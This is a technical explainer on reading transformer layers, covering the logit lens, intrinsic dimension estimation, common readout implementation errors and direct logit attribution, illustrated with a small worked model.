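# Reading transformer layers with the logit lens and intrinsic dimension

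## What is being measured

A transformer language model predicts the next piece of a text by passing vectors (lists of a few thousand numbers each) through a stack of layers. The vectors in the middle of the stack have no labels, and much of interpretability research, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, looks for ways to interpret them. Researchers often use two measurements. The logit lens turns a single vector into a ranked list of words. Intrinsic dimension, estimated from a cloud of thousands of vectors, is the number of independent ways the cloud varies around each of its points. The second measurement doesn't use a vocabulary, so it can also be applied to other numerical data, such as a table of rainfall figures.

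### One prompt, from text to probabilities

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) used the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of" to introduce these methods to people with no background in machine learning. A decoder transformer, the design behind GPT-style models, first splits the text into tokens, the units of its fixed vocabulary. Many tokens are whole words and many are fragments. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's open models, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. Each token takes up one position in the sequence. For each position, the model looks up a vector in an embedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

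Each layer then changes the vector at every position in two steps. Attention comes first: it forms a weighted sum of linearly transformed vectors from this position and earlier ones, and adds the result to the vector already there. Next comes a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on one position at a time. It multiplies by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number and multiplies by a second matrix, and the layer adds that result too. With $h_i^l$ for the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, the formulas of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, come down to

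$$m_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^l(h_1^{l-1},\dots,h_i^{l-1}), \qquad h_i^{l} = m_i^{l} + \mathrm{MLP}^l(m_i^{l}).$$

Current models also normalise the copy of the vector that goes into each step, which the formulas leave out. The causal mask prevents attention at position $i$ from using later positions. So the vector at "of" can take in information from every token in the prompt, while the vector at "The" can use only its own.

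Each layer adds to the vector rather than replacing it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called the running sum the residual stream and pointed out that whatever a layer adds stays in the sum unless a later layer cancels it. The hidden state is the value of that sum at one position after a given layer. Papers often use "activation", "representation" and even "embedding" for the same vector.

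After the last layer the model rescales the hidden state with a final norm. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 uses, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. The rescaled vector then goes through the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one column per vocabulary token, and out comes one score per token, the logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

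$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h^L)\,W_U\big), \qquad \mathrm{softmax}(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "Rome", "Florence" and "the", with logits 5, 3 and 0. The exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of 0.876, 0.118 and 0.006. Adding 10 to all three logits would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the differences between the logits.

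The final norm and the unembedding make up the output head, which runs at every position. At the token "The", for example, the model predicts the token that follows "The". Only the last position has access to the whole prompt, so experimenters usually look there. To produce more than one token, the software appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs the model again.

### Comparing predictions, and interfering with a run

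The entropy $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. The three-token example has an entropy of 0.58 bits. An even split over the three tokens would give 1.58 bits, and complete certainty would give 0.

KL divergence measures how poorly one distribution $q$ approximates another, $p$: $D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_k p_k \log (p_k/q_k)$. It is zero only when the two are identical, and its value depends on their order. With the example as $p$ and the even split as $q$, it is 1.01 bits; with the two swapped, it is 1.97 bits. A KL value between two layers' predictions is therefore not a distance in the ordinary sense, and anyone who reports one has to say which layer's prediction is $p$ and which is $q$.

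Neither quantity shows which parts of the model produced a prediction, so researchers investigate that by intervening in the run. Ablation removes a component's output, or a direction in a hidden state, and lets the rest of the run proceed. Researchers commonly replace what they removed with zeros, an average over many prompts, or the value from one other prompt. The choice matters because zeros can push the model into states unlike any that occur in normal use, and then, as Ferrando and colleagues warn, the damage may reveal little about the component.

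Activation patching copies an internal vector from a run on one prompt into a run on another. Lincroft and colleagues give an example with one prompt about the Eiffel Tower and another about the Colosseum. They take the hidden state at "Tower" after layer 20 and put it into the Colosseum run at the same layer. The patch changes the output on the Colosseum prompt from "Rome" to "Paris", so in that setting one vector was enough to transfer the answer.

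### What the output head makes of one vector

The output head normally runs only on the last layer's hidden state, but it can also run on earlier ones because hidden states have the same length at every layer. In the 2020 post *interpreting GPT*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist tried this with GPT-2 and found that the intermediate layers often gave sensible guesses at the next token. The name "logit lens" comes from that post.

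The logit lens shows only which tokens the output head would rank highest if it received an intermediate layer's vector directly. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction if nothing more were added to the residual stream. Later layers do add to it, so a token that leads at layer 10 can lose its place by layer 30. The vector may also contain information that later layers depend on but that doesn't correspond to any of the top-ranked tokens.

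The Eiffel Tower example is a small instance of this. The lens readout of the layer-20 hidden state at "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third, yet patching the same vector into the other run produced "Paris". Presumably the later layers raised "Paris" above "France" because the prompt in that run ends in "the city of". The readout was not wrong about the vector, but its top entry would have been a wrong prediction of the vector's effect.

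The logit lens would not work on every possible model. Nostalgebraist imagined one that computes exactly what GPT-2 computes, except that each layer first applies an arbitrary rotation to its input vector. All the information would survive, but the lens would produce gibberish because the unembedding fits only the last layer's coordinates. The post gives two reasons why real models tend not to do this. Layers add to the vector instead of replacing it, which favours keeping the same coordinates throughout, and the usual penalty on large weights favours many small changes over one big one. This explanation is plausible but unproven, and Nostalgebraist conceded that it fits badly with one of the post's observations, that GPT-2's hidden states stop looking like the input token after the first layer.

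### How many ways a cloud varies

A few thousand beads strung on a spring-shaped wire illustrate intrinsic dimension. Specifying a bead's position in the room takes three numbers, so the ambient dimension is 3. If the wire's shape is known, the distance along it is enough, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. A loosely rolled sheet of paper also has an ambient dimension of 3, but two numbers fix a point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. Principal component analysis (PCA), which identifies the straight directions along which data vary, would find three directions for both shapes because neither lies in a flat plane.

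One can get at the intrinsic dimension without seeing the wire, by counting neighbours. Draw a small ball around a bead, count the beads inside, then double the radius. On the wire the count roughly doubles. On the sheet it grows fourfold, in a solid lump eightfold, and in $d$ dimensions by a factor of $2^d$. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, use the exact version of this idea, the pointwise dimension:

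$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\log \mu(B(x,r))}{\log r},$$

where $\mu(B(x,r))$ is the share of the data within distance $r$ of the point $x$. The formula already hints at trouble. At $d = 20$, doubling the radius multiplies the expected count by about a million, and nobody collects enough points to watch that happen. Practical estimators such as TwoNN work from the ratios between distances to nearest neighbours instead.

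The radius also cannot shrink to zero with real data. A sheet of paper, for example, looks two-dimensional, but it has a thickness, so at a fine enough scale it is three-dimensional. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019) state in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* that the estimated dimension of real-world data always depends on the scale of distances, and that an estimate is reliable only if it stays roughly the same over a range of scales.

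Measuring intrinsic dimension in a language model requires choosing which hidden states make up the point cloud. Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 prompts from wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, through Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B, and kept the hidden state at the last position after each layer. This gives each layer a cloud of 10,000 points in 4,096 ambient dimensions, and the estimator returns one number per cloud. That number describes the model together with the collection of texts, so a single prompt has no dimension in this sense.

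The same two authors point out that a vocabulary is finite, so prompts of finite length can produce only a countable set of hidden states, and a countable set of isolated points has dimension zero. Taken literally, the true intrinsic dimension of a language model's hidden states is therefore zero at every layer, yet the estimators return positive values that differ from layer to layer. Those values still describe something about how the points lie relative to one another, but they can't be the quantity in the formula.

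Ansuini and colleagues began the systematic use of such estimates on network layers, working with image classifiers. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, a standard image network, they estimated a dimension of about 18, whereas PCA needed about 200 directions to cover 90% of the variance. They took the gap as a sign that the data lie on a strongly curved surface, like the rolled sheet but with more dimensions. They also found that dimension rises and then falls from layer to layer, and *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), a separate paper from the same weeks, reported a similar pattern.

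A change in the lens readouts or the estimated dimension is not, by itself, evidence of a change in the other. Suppose, as nostalgebraist imagined, that layer 20 applied one fixed rotation to all its hidden states and layer 21 undid it. The model's output would stay the same. The distances between points, and therefore the estimated dimension, would also stay the same, but the lens readouts at layer 20 would become meaningless. The dimension could also rise while the readouts barely change. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings mostly interact with a relatively small fraction of the residual stream's dimensions, so hidden states can vary a great deal in directions that hardly affect the logits.

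*LLM-Microscope* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source toolkit that includes both a logit lens and an intrinsic dimension estimate. The toolkit also measures how much context each token's hidden states retain and how nearly linear the step from one layer to the next is.

### The same term in fine-tuning

"Intrinsic dimension" has a second meaning in the literature on language models, and a search for the term will turn up both. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a particular task. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, asked how few adjustable numbers this takes. Following a method from Li and colleagues (2018), they froze the model's original weights $\theta_0$ and trained only a short vector $\theta^d$, which a fixed random projection $P$ spreads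 over all the weights:

$$\theta = \theta_0 + P(\theta^d).$$

The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ that reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning. If ordinary fine-tuning gets 85% accuracy, the target is 76.5%. RoBERTa-Large has hundreds of millions of weights, but about 200 numbers were enough to reach the target on MRPC, a task of deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. QQP, a similar task with pairs of questions, required about 800.

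This is a different quantity from the neighbour-based estimate. It concerns weights rather than hidden states, and it is specific to a task and a score threshold. Finding it takes many training runs, whereas the neighbour-based estimate needs only stored vectors. Aghajanyan and colleagues regard their figures as upper bounds, since a better projection than a random one might need fewer numbers, while Ansuini and colleagues treat their own estimates above about 20 as lower bounds. In a paper, a curve of dimension against layer usually refers to hidden states, and a table with one figure per task usually refers to fine-tuning.

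## Producing a chart of predictions layer by layer

The logit lens needs one prompt, one run of the model and no training. Its formula is the output head's formula with an intermediate hidden state in place of the final one:

$$p_i^{l} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{Norm}(h_i^{l})\,W_U\big)$$

$\mathrm{Norm}$ and $W_U$ are the model's own final norm and unembedding, including the learned scale and offset. The result is a probability for every vocabulary token at every position $i$ after every layer $l$. A chart has one cell for each layer and position. A cell has no room for 50,000 probabilities, so the chart's author must choose a summary, and that choice affects what readers conclude.

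### From one run to a grid

1. Run the prompt through the model once and store the hidden state at every position after every layer. Many libraries return these on request. Otherwise one attaches hooks, small functions that copy the output of a chosen part of the model while it runs.
2. Apply the final norm to each stored vector separately.
3. Multiply each normalised vector by the unembedding to get logits, and repeat anything else the model does to its logits, such as adding a bias.
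4. Apply the softmax.
5. Keep the top few tokens and one or two summary numbers per cell. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a stretch of 20 positions already produces about 48 million probabilities.
6. Plot layers along one axis and positions along the other.

Tools differ in how they orient the grid. The charts in the 2020 post *interpreting GPT* have layers on the vertical axis. So does the online demo of LLM-Microscope by Razzhigaev and colleagues, with the deepest layer at the bottom. PatchLens, the teaching tool from Lincroft and colleagues, gives each position a row and each layer a column. In all three, a cell labelled with a token contains a prediction for the next token, which is easy to forget. As a reminder, the charts in the post show the input tokens along the bottom and the correct next tokens along the top.

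Charts of large models usually skip layers because they don't all fit on a screen. Llama-3.1-405B, for example, has 126 layers, while the PatchLens grid has room for 8 to 12. Skipping layers is harmless for a first look, but it can lead to errors about the layer at which a word first appears.

This example uses a model small enough to work out by hand, with three layers, hidden states of two numbers and a vocabulary of three tokens. Its unembedding vectors are (1, 0) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, −1) for "the". The prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the hidden states at its last position are (0, 2) after the first layer, (2, 2) after the second and (6, 1) after the third. The final norm is an RMSNorm with no learned scale (gain), so it only divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries.

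For (0, 2), the mean of the squares is 2 and its root is 1.41, so the normalised vector is (0, 1.41). Multiplying by the unembedding gives logits of 0 for "Paris", 1.41 for "Rome" and −1.41 for "the". The softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.187, 0.768 and 0.045. The same steps give "Paris" a probability of 0.49 after layer 2 and 0.73 after layer 3. Layer 3 is the last layer, so 0.73 is also the model's actual output for "Paris".

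### What a cell shows and what it hides

In the usual chart, as Lincroft and colleagues describe it, each cell shows the top token and is coloured by a probability, a rank or an entropy. The table gives these for the small model, along with two other common choices. Entropy, KL divergence and loss are in bits.

| Layer | Top token | Its probability | Rank of "Paris" | Entropy | KL from final output | Loss if "Paris" comes next |
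|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rome | 0.77 | 2 | 0.95 | 1.04 | 2.42 |
| 2 | Paris and Rome tie | 0.49 | 1 (tie) | 1.14 | 0.20 | 1.04 |
| 3 | Paris | 0.73 | 1 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.45 |

The top token is the easiest summary to read, but it discards the most information. At layer 2 the two cities have exactly equal probabilities, and the software will typically print whichever comes first in the vocabulary. Depending on that order, "Paris" first appears at layer 2 or layer 3, even though the hidden states are identical. Colouring each cell by the top token's probability would at least show the reader that a prediction at 0.49 is not settled. The 2020 post coloured its first charts by the top token's logit instead, which is less useful because a logit is meaningful only relative to the other logits in its cell.

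Rank is the position, in each layer's list of predictions, of the token that the model eventually outputs. It shows a token rising long before that token reaches first place, but it doesn't distinguish a near tie from a distant second place.

Entropy doesn't show which token is most likely. In the table, layer 1 has a slightly lower entropy than layer 3, so a chart coloured by entropy would make the first layer's prediction look more certain than the last layer's, even though the first layer's top token is the wrong city. The chart should therefore also show each layer's top token.

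KL divergence from the final output takes every token into account and is zero at the last layer by construction. The table uses $D(p^{L}\,\|\,p^{l})$, with the final distribution first. A small value means the readout is already close to what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct.

The loss, $-\log p_i^l[w_{i+1}]$, measures correctness, where $w_{i+1}$ is the token that comes next in the text. If the text continues with "Paris", the loss falls from 2.42 to 0.45 bits. If it continues with "Rome", as it might in a joke about a replica, the loss rises from 0.38 to 2.12 bits over the same three layers. A rising loss therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the later layers are broken.

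Experimenters who care about only a few answers sometimes rescale the probabilities so that those answers add up to 1. In *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration*, Singh, Goyal and Sharma (2026) measured predictions with and without this rescaling. They asked three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake, with "A" or "B" as the answer. Over the full vocabulary, the top token in the middle layers was often an ordinary word instead of a letter. Accuracy on the original articles was therefore near zero until about layer 22 of 32, whereas random guessing between the two letters would score 50%. The low score reflects the scoring rule as much as the hidden states, because an ordinary word counts as a wrong answer.

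Restricting the choice to the two letters removes that problem, but it can show a moderate preference at a layer where neither letter is a serious candidate. For example, full-vocabulary probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 become 67% and 33%. Singh and colleagues found that the two measures agreed on all their large effects at the final layer. They based no claim on the one small effect that changed sign between the measures.

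The wording of the prompt can also spoil a chart. The lens works best when the continuation is one predictable token. Lincroft and colleagues note that a prompt ending at a sentence boundary produces punctuation, and that an answer spanning several tokens appears only as its first fragment. In a workshop they ran, one participant tried "man: woman, king: queen, actor: actress, pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly, but the last one predicted "co", presumably the start of "copilot". A trailing space also changes the predicted token. Trailing spaces produced misleading charts in an early version of PatchLens, and two pilot users lost confidence in the tool before the developers started cleaning up whitespace automatically.

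### Errors and their symptoms

One should compare the last row with the model's own output before interpreting any rows. At the final hidden state, the lens does the same computation as the output head, so its logits should match the model's, apart from small rounding differences. Singh and colleagues state this property for their readout. It's better to compare logits than top tokens, because several common mistakes leave the top token unchanged.

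**The norm is missing.** Without it, the last hidden state (6, 1) gives logits of 6, 1 and −7, and the probability of "Paris" is 0.99 instead of 0.73. At layer 1 it drops from 0.19 to 0.12. The top token at each layer stays the same, because an RMSNorm without gain only shortens or lengthens a vector, which doesn't change the order of the logits. A chart that prints only words therefore doesn't reveal the mistake. A chart of probabilities shows exaggerated confidence, which usually grows with depth because hidden states tend to get longer. In most real models the norm also has a learned gain for each coordinate, so omitting the norm can change the words as well.

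Readers can pick up this mistake from published formulas. Northeastern University's *Week 1*, a page of course notes on interpretability, gives the lens as the unembedding times the hidden state, with no norm. *LogitLens without bias (GPT2)* defines the "LM head" as the final norm followed by the matrix. In many code libraries, however, the module with that name is the matrix alone, so two people who "apply the LM head" can get different charts.

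**The last layer goes through the norm twice.** Some software, including the Hugging Face versions of GPT-2 and Llama, applies the final norm to the last hidden state it returns but not to the earlier ones. A loop that normalises every entry then normalises the last one twice. This makes no difference in the small model, because a vector whose root mean square is already 1 is unchanged. With a gain of (0.5, 2), however, the last row should be "Paris" 0.51 and "Rome" 0.41, but normalising twice gives "Paris" 0.27 and "Rome" 0.71. The typical symptom is a chart that converges smoothly and then changes abruptly in its last row.

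The reverse mistake, applying only the unembedding matrix to every entry in such a list, is worse because the check doesn't catch it. The last row matches the model's output exactly, since that entry is already normalised, but every other row lacks the norm. Calvin University's *Demo of Logits and Embeddings from a Language Model* passes entries of the list straight to the head, which is correct only if the head includes the norm. A safer method is to hook the output of the last layer before the final norm, then apply the norm and the unembedding matrix to every layer.

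**It is easy to misnumber the layers by one.** The model in the Calvin demo has 12 layers, but the list has 13 entries because entry 0 is the embedding, the vector before any layer has run. Treating entries 0 to 11 as the 12 layers plots the embedding as layer 1 and omits the final layer. In the small model, the faulty chart would end on a tie between "Paris" and "Rome". GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embedding and unembedding, so the first row of its faulty chart would mostly repeat the prompt. Many models use separate matrices, and their embedding row may not decode to anything recognizable.

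The last-row check can also miss a wrong layer label. Some authors number layers from 0 and others from 1, so the same layer may be "layer 20" in one paper and "layer 21" in another. To test the labels, one can patch a stored vector back into the same run at the layer on its label. If the output changes, the label is wrong.

**A bias or a cap is missing.** In GPT-2, the final LayerNorm's learned offset $\beta$ adds $\beta W_U$ to the logits, a vector that doesn't depend on the prompt. If the code omits it, the lens's final-layer logits differ from the model's by that same vector on every prompt, which can be checked by comparing the difference on two unrelated prompts. Some analysts omit the offset on purpose, reasoning that a term independent of the input can't reveal anything about a particular hidden state. That is a reasonable choice, but the chart's last row will no longer match the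 model's output, and the chart should include a note explaining why.

Google's Gemma 2 models cap each logit $z$ by passing it through $30\tanh(z/30)$, which keeps it between −30 and 30. Logits of 20 and 10 become about 17.5 and 9.6, so the gap between them shrinks from 10 to 7.8. The order of the tokens doesn't change. Code that skips the cap therefore ranks the tokens correctly but gives the top one too high a probability. A missing norm has a similar effect, but the excess from skipping the cap is greatest where the logits are largest.

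### GPT-2 in the 2020 post

The charts in *interpreting GPT* show the largest GPT-2's predictions at each layer for a passage from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top tokens in the lowest layers were often nonsense. Later layers predicted words of the right grammatical type or register, and layers after those made better guesses, though some positions lacked one of these stages. After "We train GPT-3, an aut", the earlier layers predicted "oreceptor" before the model settled on the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", the prediction changed from an early "million" to a comma, but the true next token was "billion", so a column of the chart can converge on a wrong token.

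The predictions changed more smoothly from layer to layer when measured by rank. By the middle layers, the model's final prediction was usually already near the top of the list, even where it was not yet first. Nostalgebraist took this to mean that GPT-2 forms a fairly good guess midway and refines it in the remaining layers.

Copying a rare word was an exception. The test sentence used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, and at the second occurrence the model correctly predicted "plasma", but the word ranked low until the very last layers. In another test, on repeating text, the upper half of the layers came to predict the repetition, while the lower half still didn't after several rounds. Both patterns are visible in the prompt, so nostalgebraist was surprised that they appeared so late. We can't tell from the readouts whether the information was absent from the earlier hidden states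 or present in a form that the unembedding doesn't decode. The second seems more likely for "plasma", since the model did retrieve the word in the end.

The post's boldest claim was that GPT-2 discards its input immediately. The input row had a much higher KL divergence from the final output than any later row, and after one layer the distribution was closer to the output than to the input. Since KL divergence is not a distance, two commenters suggested comparing each layer with the input instead. Nostalgebraist added those charts, which still showed a jump, but a much smaller one. The input token often kept a rank in the hundreds or low thousands out of about 50,000. "Plasma" kept a strikingly good rank at its first appearance. Nostalgebraist guessed that early layers preserve rare words for later copying, but noted that "G" and "PT" in the other passage were not well preserved, which counts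 against the guess.

These findings come from a few passages and one old model, GPT-2. The readout also normalised each vector without applying the learned scale and offset in the formula at the start of this section, so its probabilities may not have matched GPT-2's own. The general pattern of rough readouts in early layers and close ones in late layers has held up, though how late varies. In the newer models that Singh and colleagues tested, the answer letter appeared only about two-thirds of the way up. Citing earlier work, Goswami and Bompilwar (2024) report in *Lenses* that the plain lens works poorly on some models, such as BLOOM and the smallest OPT.

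### The lens in LLM-Microscope

LLM-Microscope offers the lens in two forms. One prints the top token in each cell and colours it by the model's confidence; the published example has Llama3-8B counting in German. The other replaces the words with the loss on the true next token, computed separately at every layer:

$$E_i^l = -\log p_i^l[w_{i+1}], \qquad p_i^l = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{LMhead}(h_i^l)\big).$$

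Razzhigaev and colleagues use the loss chart to separate tokens that the model predicts correctly at an early layer from those that require its full depth. Unlike grids of top tokens, losses can be averaged, so a thousand passages can be summarized in one curve of mean loss against layer. But the average can hide two very different groups of tokens, such as word endings that are easy to predict from the first few layers and names that become predictable only near the last layer.

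The printed formula has no final norm, which could be a matter of notation or a real omission, as the two definitions of "LM head" above show. The demo's "Select Normalization" menu doesn't resolve this, because the label could equally refer to a colour scale or a norm. Users of the toolkit can settle the question by checking in the code whether an intermediate hidden state passes through the final norm before the matrix is applied. The last-row comparison alone can't settle it, for the reason given earlier. The loss is particularly sensitive to a missing norm. If "Rome" were the true next token in the small model, the last layer's loss would be 2.1 bits with the norm and 7.2 bits without it, so omitting the norm greatly inflates the loss on every confident error.

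Razzhigaev and colleagues also list multimodal models, which take images as well as text, among those the toolkit supports, but they report no multimodal experiment. In principle the lens works on these models unchanged, because their language part keeps hidden states of the same length for image and text positions, and the unembedding can take either. The loss is harder to apply because it requires a true next token, and within a stretch of image positions there usually isn't one. The paper also lists a broader limitation, that an output head trained for the last layer may not reflect what the earlier layers do.

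### Readouts from inside a layer

A chart with one row per layer combines the effects of the attention and MLP steps. *LogitLens4LLMs* (Wang, 2025) presents a toolkit for Llama-3.1 and Qwen-2.5 that decodes predictions at four points in each layer: the attention output, the residual stream after the attention output is added, the MLP output, and the hidden state at the end of the layer. InTraVisTo, a visualisation tool by Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues (2025), also decodes attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual states.

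Two of Wang's four points are states of the running sum, and the other two are additions to it. Suppose that in layer 3 of the small model, which takes the hidden state from (2, 2) to (6, 1), attention adds (3, 0) and the MLP adds (1, −1). The lens gives "Paris" 0.77 on the attention output alone and 0.67 on the running sum after attention, which is (5, 2). On the MLP output alone, "Paris" gets 0.67 again, but "the" is second and "Rome" is last. At the end of the layer, "Paris" has 0.73. The readouts of the running sum can be compared with the rows of an ordinary chart, but the readouts of the additions are not predictions in the same sense, because the model never passes an addition alone to the output head.

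Readouts of a layer's attention output can still be informative. Panickssery (2023), in *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, used them before Wang and found that the attention output of layer 24 in that model kept producing countries. Given "My favorite dish to eat is", the readout listed nationalities with popular cuisines, and given "Pineapples are a delicious fruit", it produced Hawaii. The model's actual continuations mentioned neither. A chart of hidden states alone could easily have failed to show this pattern, because the country words were one of many additions to the hidden state and later layers favoured more generic continuations. These few prompts suggest what the layer does but do not establish it.

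Panickssery also tried using the readouts to choose where to intervene. For "The capital of Germany is", words relevant to the question first appeared at layer 14. Mixing in the attention output from "Croissant, Cheese, Baguette" at that layer made the model continue with Paris, while doing so one layer earlier produced a sentence about "the most popular city in the world". The intervention therefore worked at the layer the readouts suggested, but one example can't show that the lens picks the right layer in general.

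Readouts inside a layer have their own implementation problems. A reader who recomputed the attention step by hand could not reproduce the attention figures in Panickssery's post, and eventually found that they had skipped the norm the model applies to that step's input. Using a hook to copy the step's output while the model runs avoids this. The same advice applies to Wang's paper, whose printed equation for a layer omits the incoming hidden state and therefore loses the running sum. The toolkit does not depend on the equation because it wraps the model's existing code, but a reimplementation from the paper would.

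In the sample output in the *LogitLens4LLMs* README, the attention output at layer 15 for "The cat sat on the" has "mat" at 85, "floor" at 12 and "carpet" at 3. The figures in every row of the sample add up to exactly 100. Probabilities for a few tokens out of a full vocabulary would rarely do that, so these are probably shares among the listed tokens, or invented for illustration. One of the toolkit's two heatmaps shows only the layers above a threshold, which makes the predictions look more settled than they would in a full chart.

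The norm causes a more basic problem with readouts of additions, because it removes the vector's size. MLP outputs of (1, −1) and (0.01, −0.01) give the same readout, with "Paris" at 0.67, but the second would barely change the running sum. The readout of an addition can therefore have a striking top token even when the addition has almost no effect on the prediction.

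## Measuring what each layer contributes to the prediction

Each row of a lens chart is a readout of the running sum, so it reflects the embedding and everything the layers so far have added. If "Paris" first becomes the top token at layer 20, that layer may have contributed most of its score, or it may have added a small final amount to a score that had been growing for ten layers. A chart of top tokens looks the same in both cases. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents a viewer that lists, for any point in the residual stream, the tokens the state decodes to and, separately, the tokens that the latest attention or MLP output promotes or suppresses.

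Researchers measure a layer's contribution in three ways. They subtract the logit lens readout before the layer from the readout after it, calculate how much the layer's output adds to the final logit, or ablate the layer and run the rest of the model again. The three methods often give different results, sometimes even about which of two layers contributes more.

### Splitting a final logit into parts

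Direct logit attribution is the calculation of what each output adds to the final logit. It works because the last hidden state is a sum. At the last position,

$$h^L = h^0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(a^l + f^l\right),$$

where $h^0$ is the embedding and $a^l$ and $f^l$ are the outputs of layer $l$'s attention step and MLP. With $g$ for the gain of the final RMSNorm, $\sigma(h^L)$ for the root mean square of $h^L$ and $w_k$ for token $k$'s column of the unembedding, the token's logit is

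$$z_k = \frac{(g \odot h^L)\cdot w_k}{\sigma(h^L)} = \sum_{c}\frac{(g \odot c)\cdot w_k}{\sigma(h^L)},$$

where $c$ runs over the embedding and every attention and MLP output. The term for $c$ is that component's direct contribution. As McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, point out, the logits are linear in the layer outputs as long as one holds the scale $\sigma(h^L)$ fixed at its value from the actual run. Splitting up a logit that the model really produced therefore involves no approximation. The approximation starts when someone uses a term to predict the logit without that component, because removing the component would also change $\sigma$.

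Dividing each addition by the shared denominator preserves its size, whereas reading out the addition separately does not. An MLP output of (1, −1) therefore contributes a hundred times as much to any logit as one of (0.01, −0.01).

With a LayerNorm, one also subtracts each component's own mean, and the learned offset becomes one more term. In Gemma 2, the terms add up to the logit before the cap. Checking the total is useful in every case because a shortfall usually means a component is missing. For example, the sum that McGrath and colleagues print omits the embedding, so code that follows it literally will give a total that is too low by the embedding's contribution. Attention outputs are sums over heads, and MLP outputs are sums over neurons, so the same formula can split them further.

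Only differences between logits affect the probabilities, so McGrath and colleagues subtract the average logit over the vocabulary from each logit. With two obvious candidate tokens, it is simpler to attribute the difference between their logits to individual layers.

### Why the lens and the attribution can rank layers differently

In the small model from the previous section, the hidden state at the last position is (0, 2) after layer 1, (2, 2) after layer 2 and (6, 1) after layer 3. Layer 2 therefore adds (2, 0) and layer 3 adds (4, −1). The table gives the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome", with the state after layer 1 counted as a single component.

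| | State after layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector added | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (4, −1) | (6, 1) |
| Lens difference: start, then changes | −1.41 | +1.41 | +1.16 | 1.16 |
| Direct attribution | −0.47 | +0.47 | +1.16 | 1.16 |

Both rows add up to the model's actual output, but the lens gives layer 2 a larger contribution than layer 3, while attribution gives layer 3 two and a half times as much as layer 2. The results differ because the lens divides each state by its own root mean square, which is 1.41, then 2, then 4.30, while attribution divides everything by 4.30.

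If $d_l$ is the difference between the two cities before normalisation, the lens change at layer $l$ comes apart into two pieces:

$$\frac{d_l}{\sigma_l} - \frac{d_{l-1}}{\sigma_{l-1}} = \frac{d_l - d_{l-1}}{\sigma_l} + d_{l-1}\left(\frac{1}{\sigma_l} - \frac{1}{\sigma_{l-1}}\right).$$

At layer 2 the first piece is the layer's addition divided by the scale at that point, 2/2 = 1.00. The second piece, 0.41, comes from the vector growing longer, so that Rome's earlier lead counts for less after normalisation. By the last layer the vector has grown again, and the same addition of 2 contributes only 0.47. Layer 3 scores 1.16 on both measures because its state is the final state and the two cities were tied before it, so there was no earlier lead to rescale.

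Hidden states usually grow with depth, so early layers tend to look more important when measured by lens changes than by attribution. A layer can also change the lens difference without favouring either token. For example, adding (2, 2) to (0, 2) would move the lens difference from −1.41 to −0.63, although the addition's direct attribution is zero.

Layer contributions can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel when added. In the table, layer 3 accounts for 100% of the net difference but only 56% of the total when signs are ignored. Oskin (2026) found in *Through the Looking Glass* that, across eighteen models, the contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. Counting by absolute value attributed a single prediction to between 3,000 and 200,000 neurons and attention channels, while counting against the net attributed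 it to dozens. Oskin interprets the opposing contributions as housekeeping, but the arithmetic alone doesn't establish this. A claim that a layer supplies "20% of the prediction" is hard to evaluate without knowing whether the denominator is the net or the absolute total.

### The contribution map in LLM-Microscope

The LLM-Microscope demo includes a heatmap of "layer-wise contribution to final token prediction". Razzhigaev and colleagues calculate contributions as the loss on the true next token after each layer, so each value describes the state accumulated up to that layer. Subtracting the values of neighbouring layers gives the change in the readout, which is still subject to the rescaling effect just described. The result also depends on which word actually comes next in the text.

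If the small model's text continues with "Paris", the loss falls by about 1.4 bits at layer 2 and 0.6 bits at layer 3. If it continues with "Rome", the loss rises by about 0.7 bits at layer 2 and 1.1 bits at layer 3. So layer 2 has the larger effect for "Paris" and layer 3 for "Rome", although every hidden state is the same in both cases. The map can show the depth at which the next token becomes predictable, but not which layers supplied the information.

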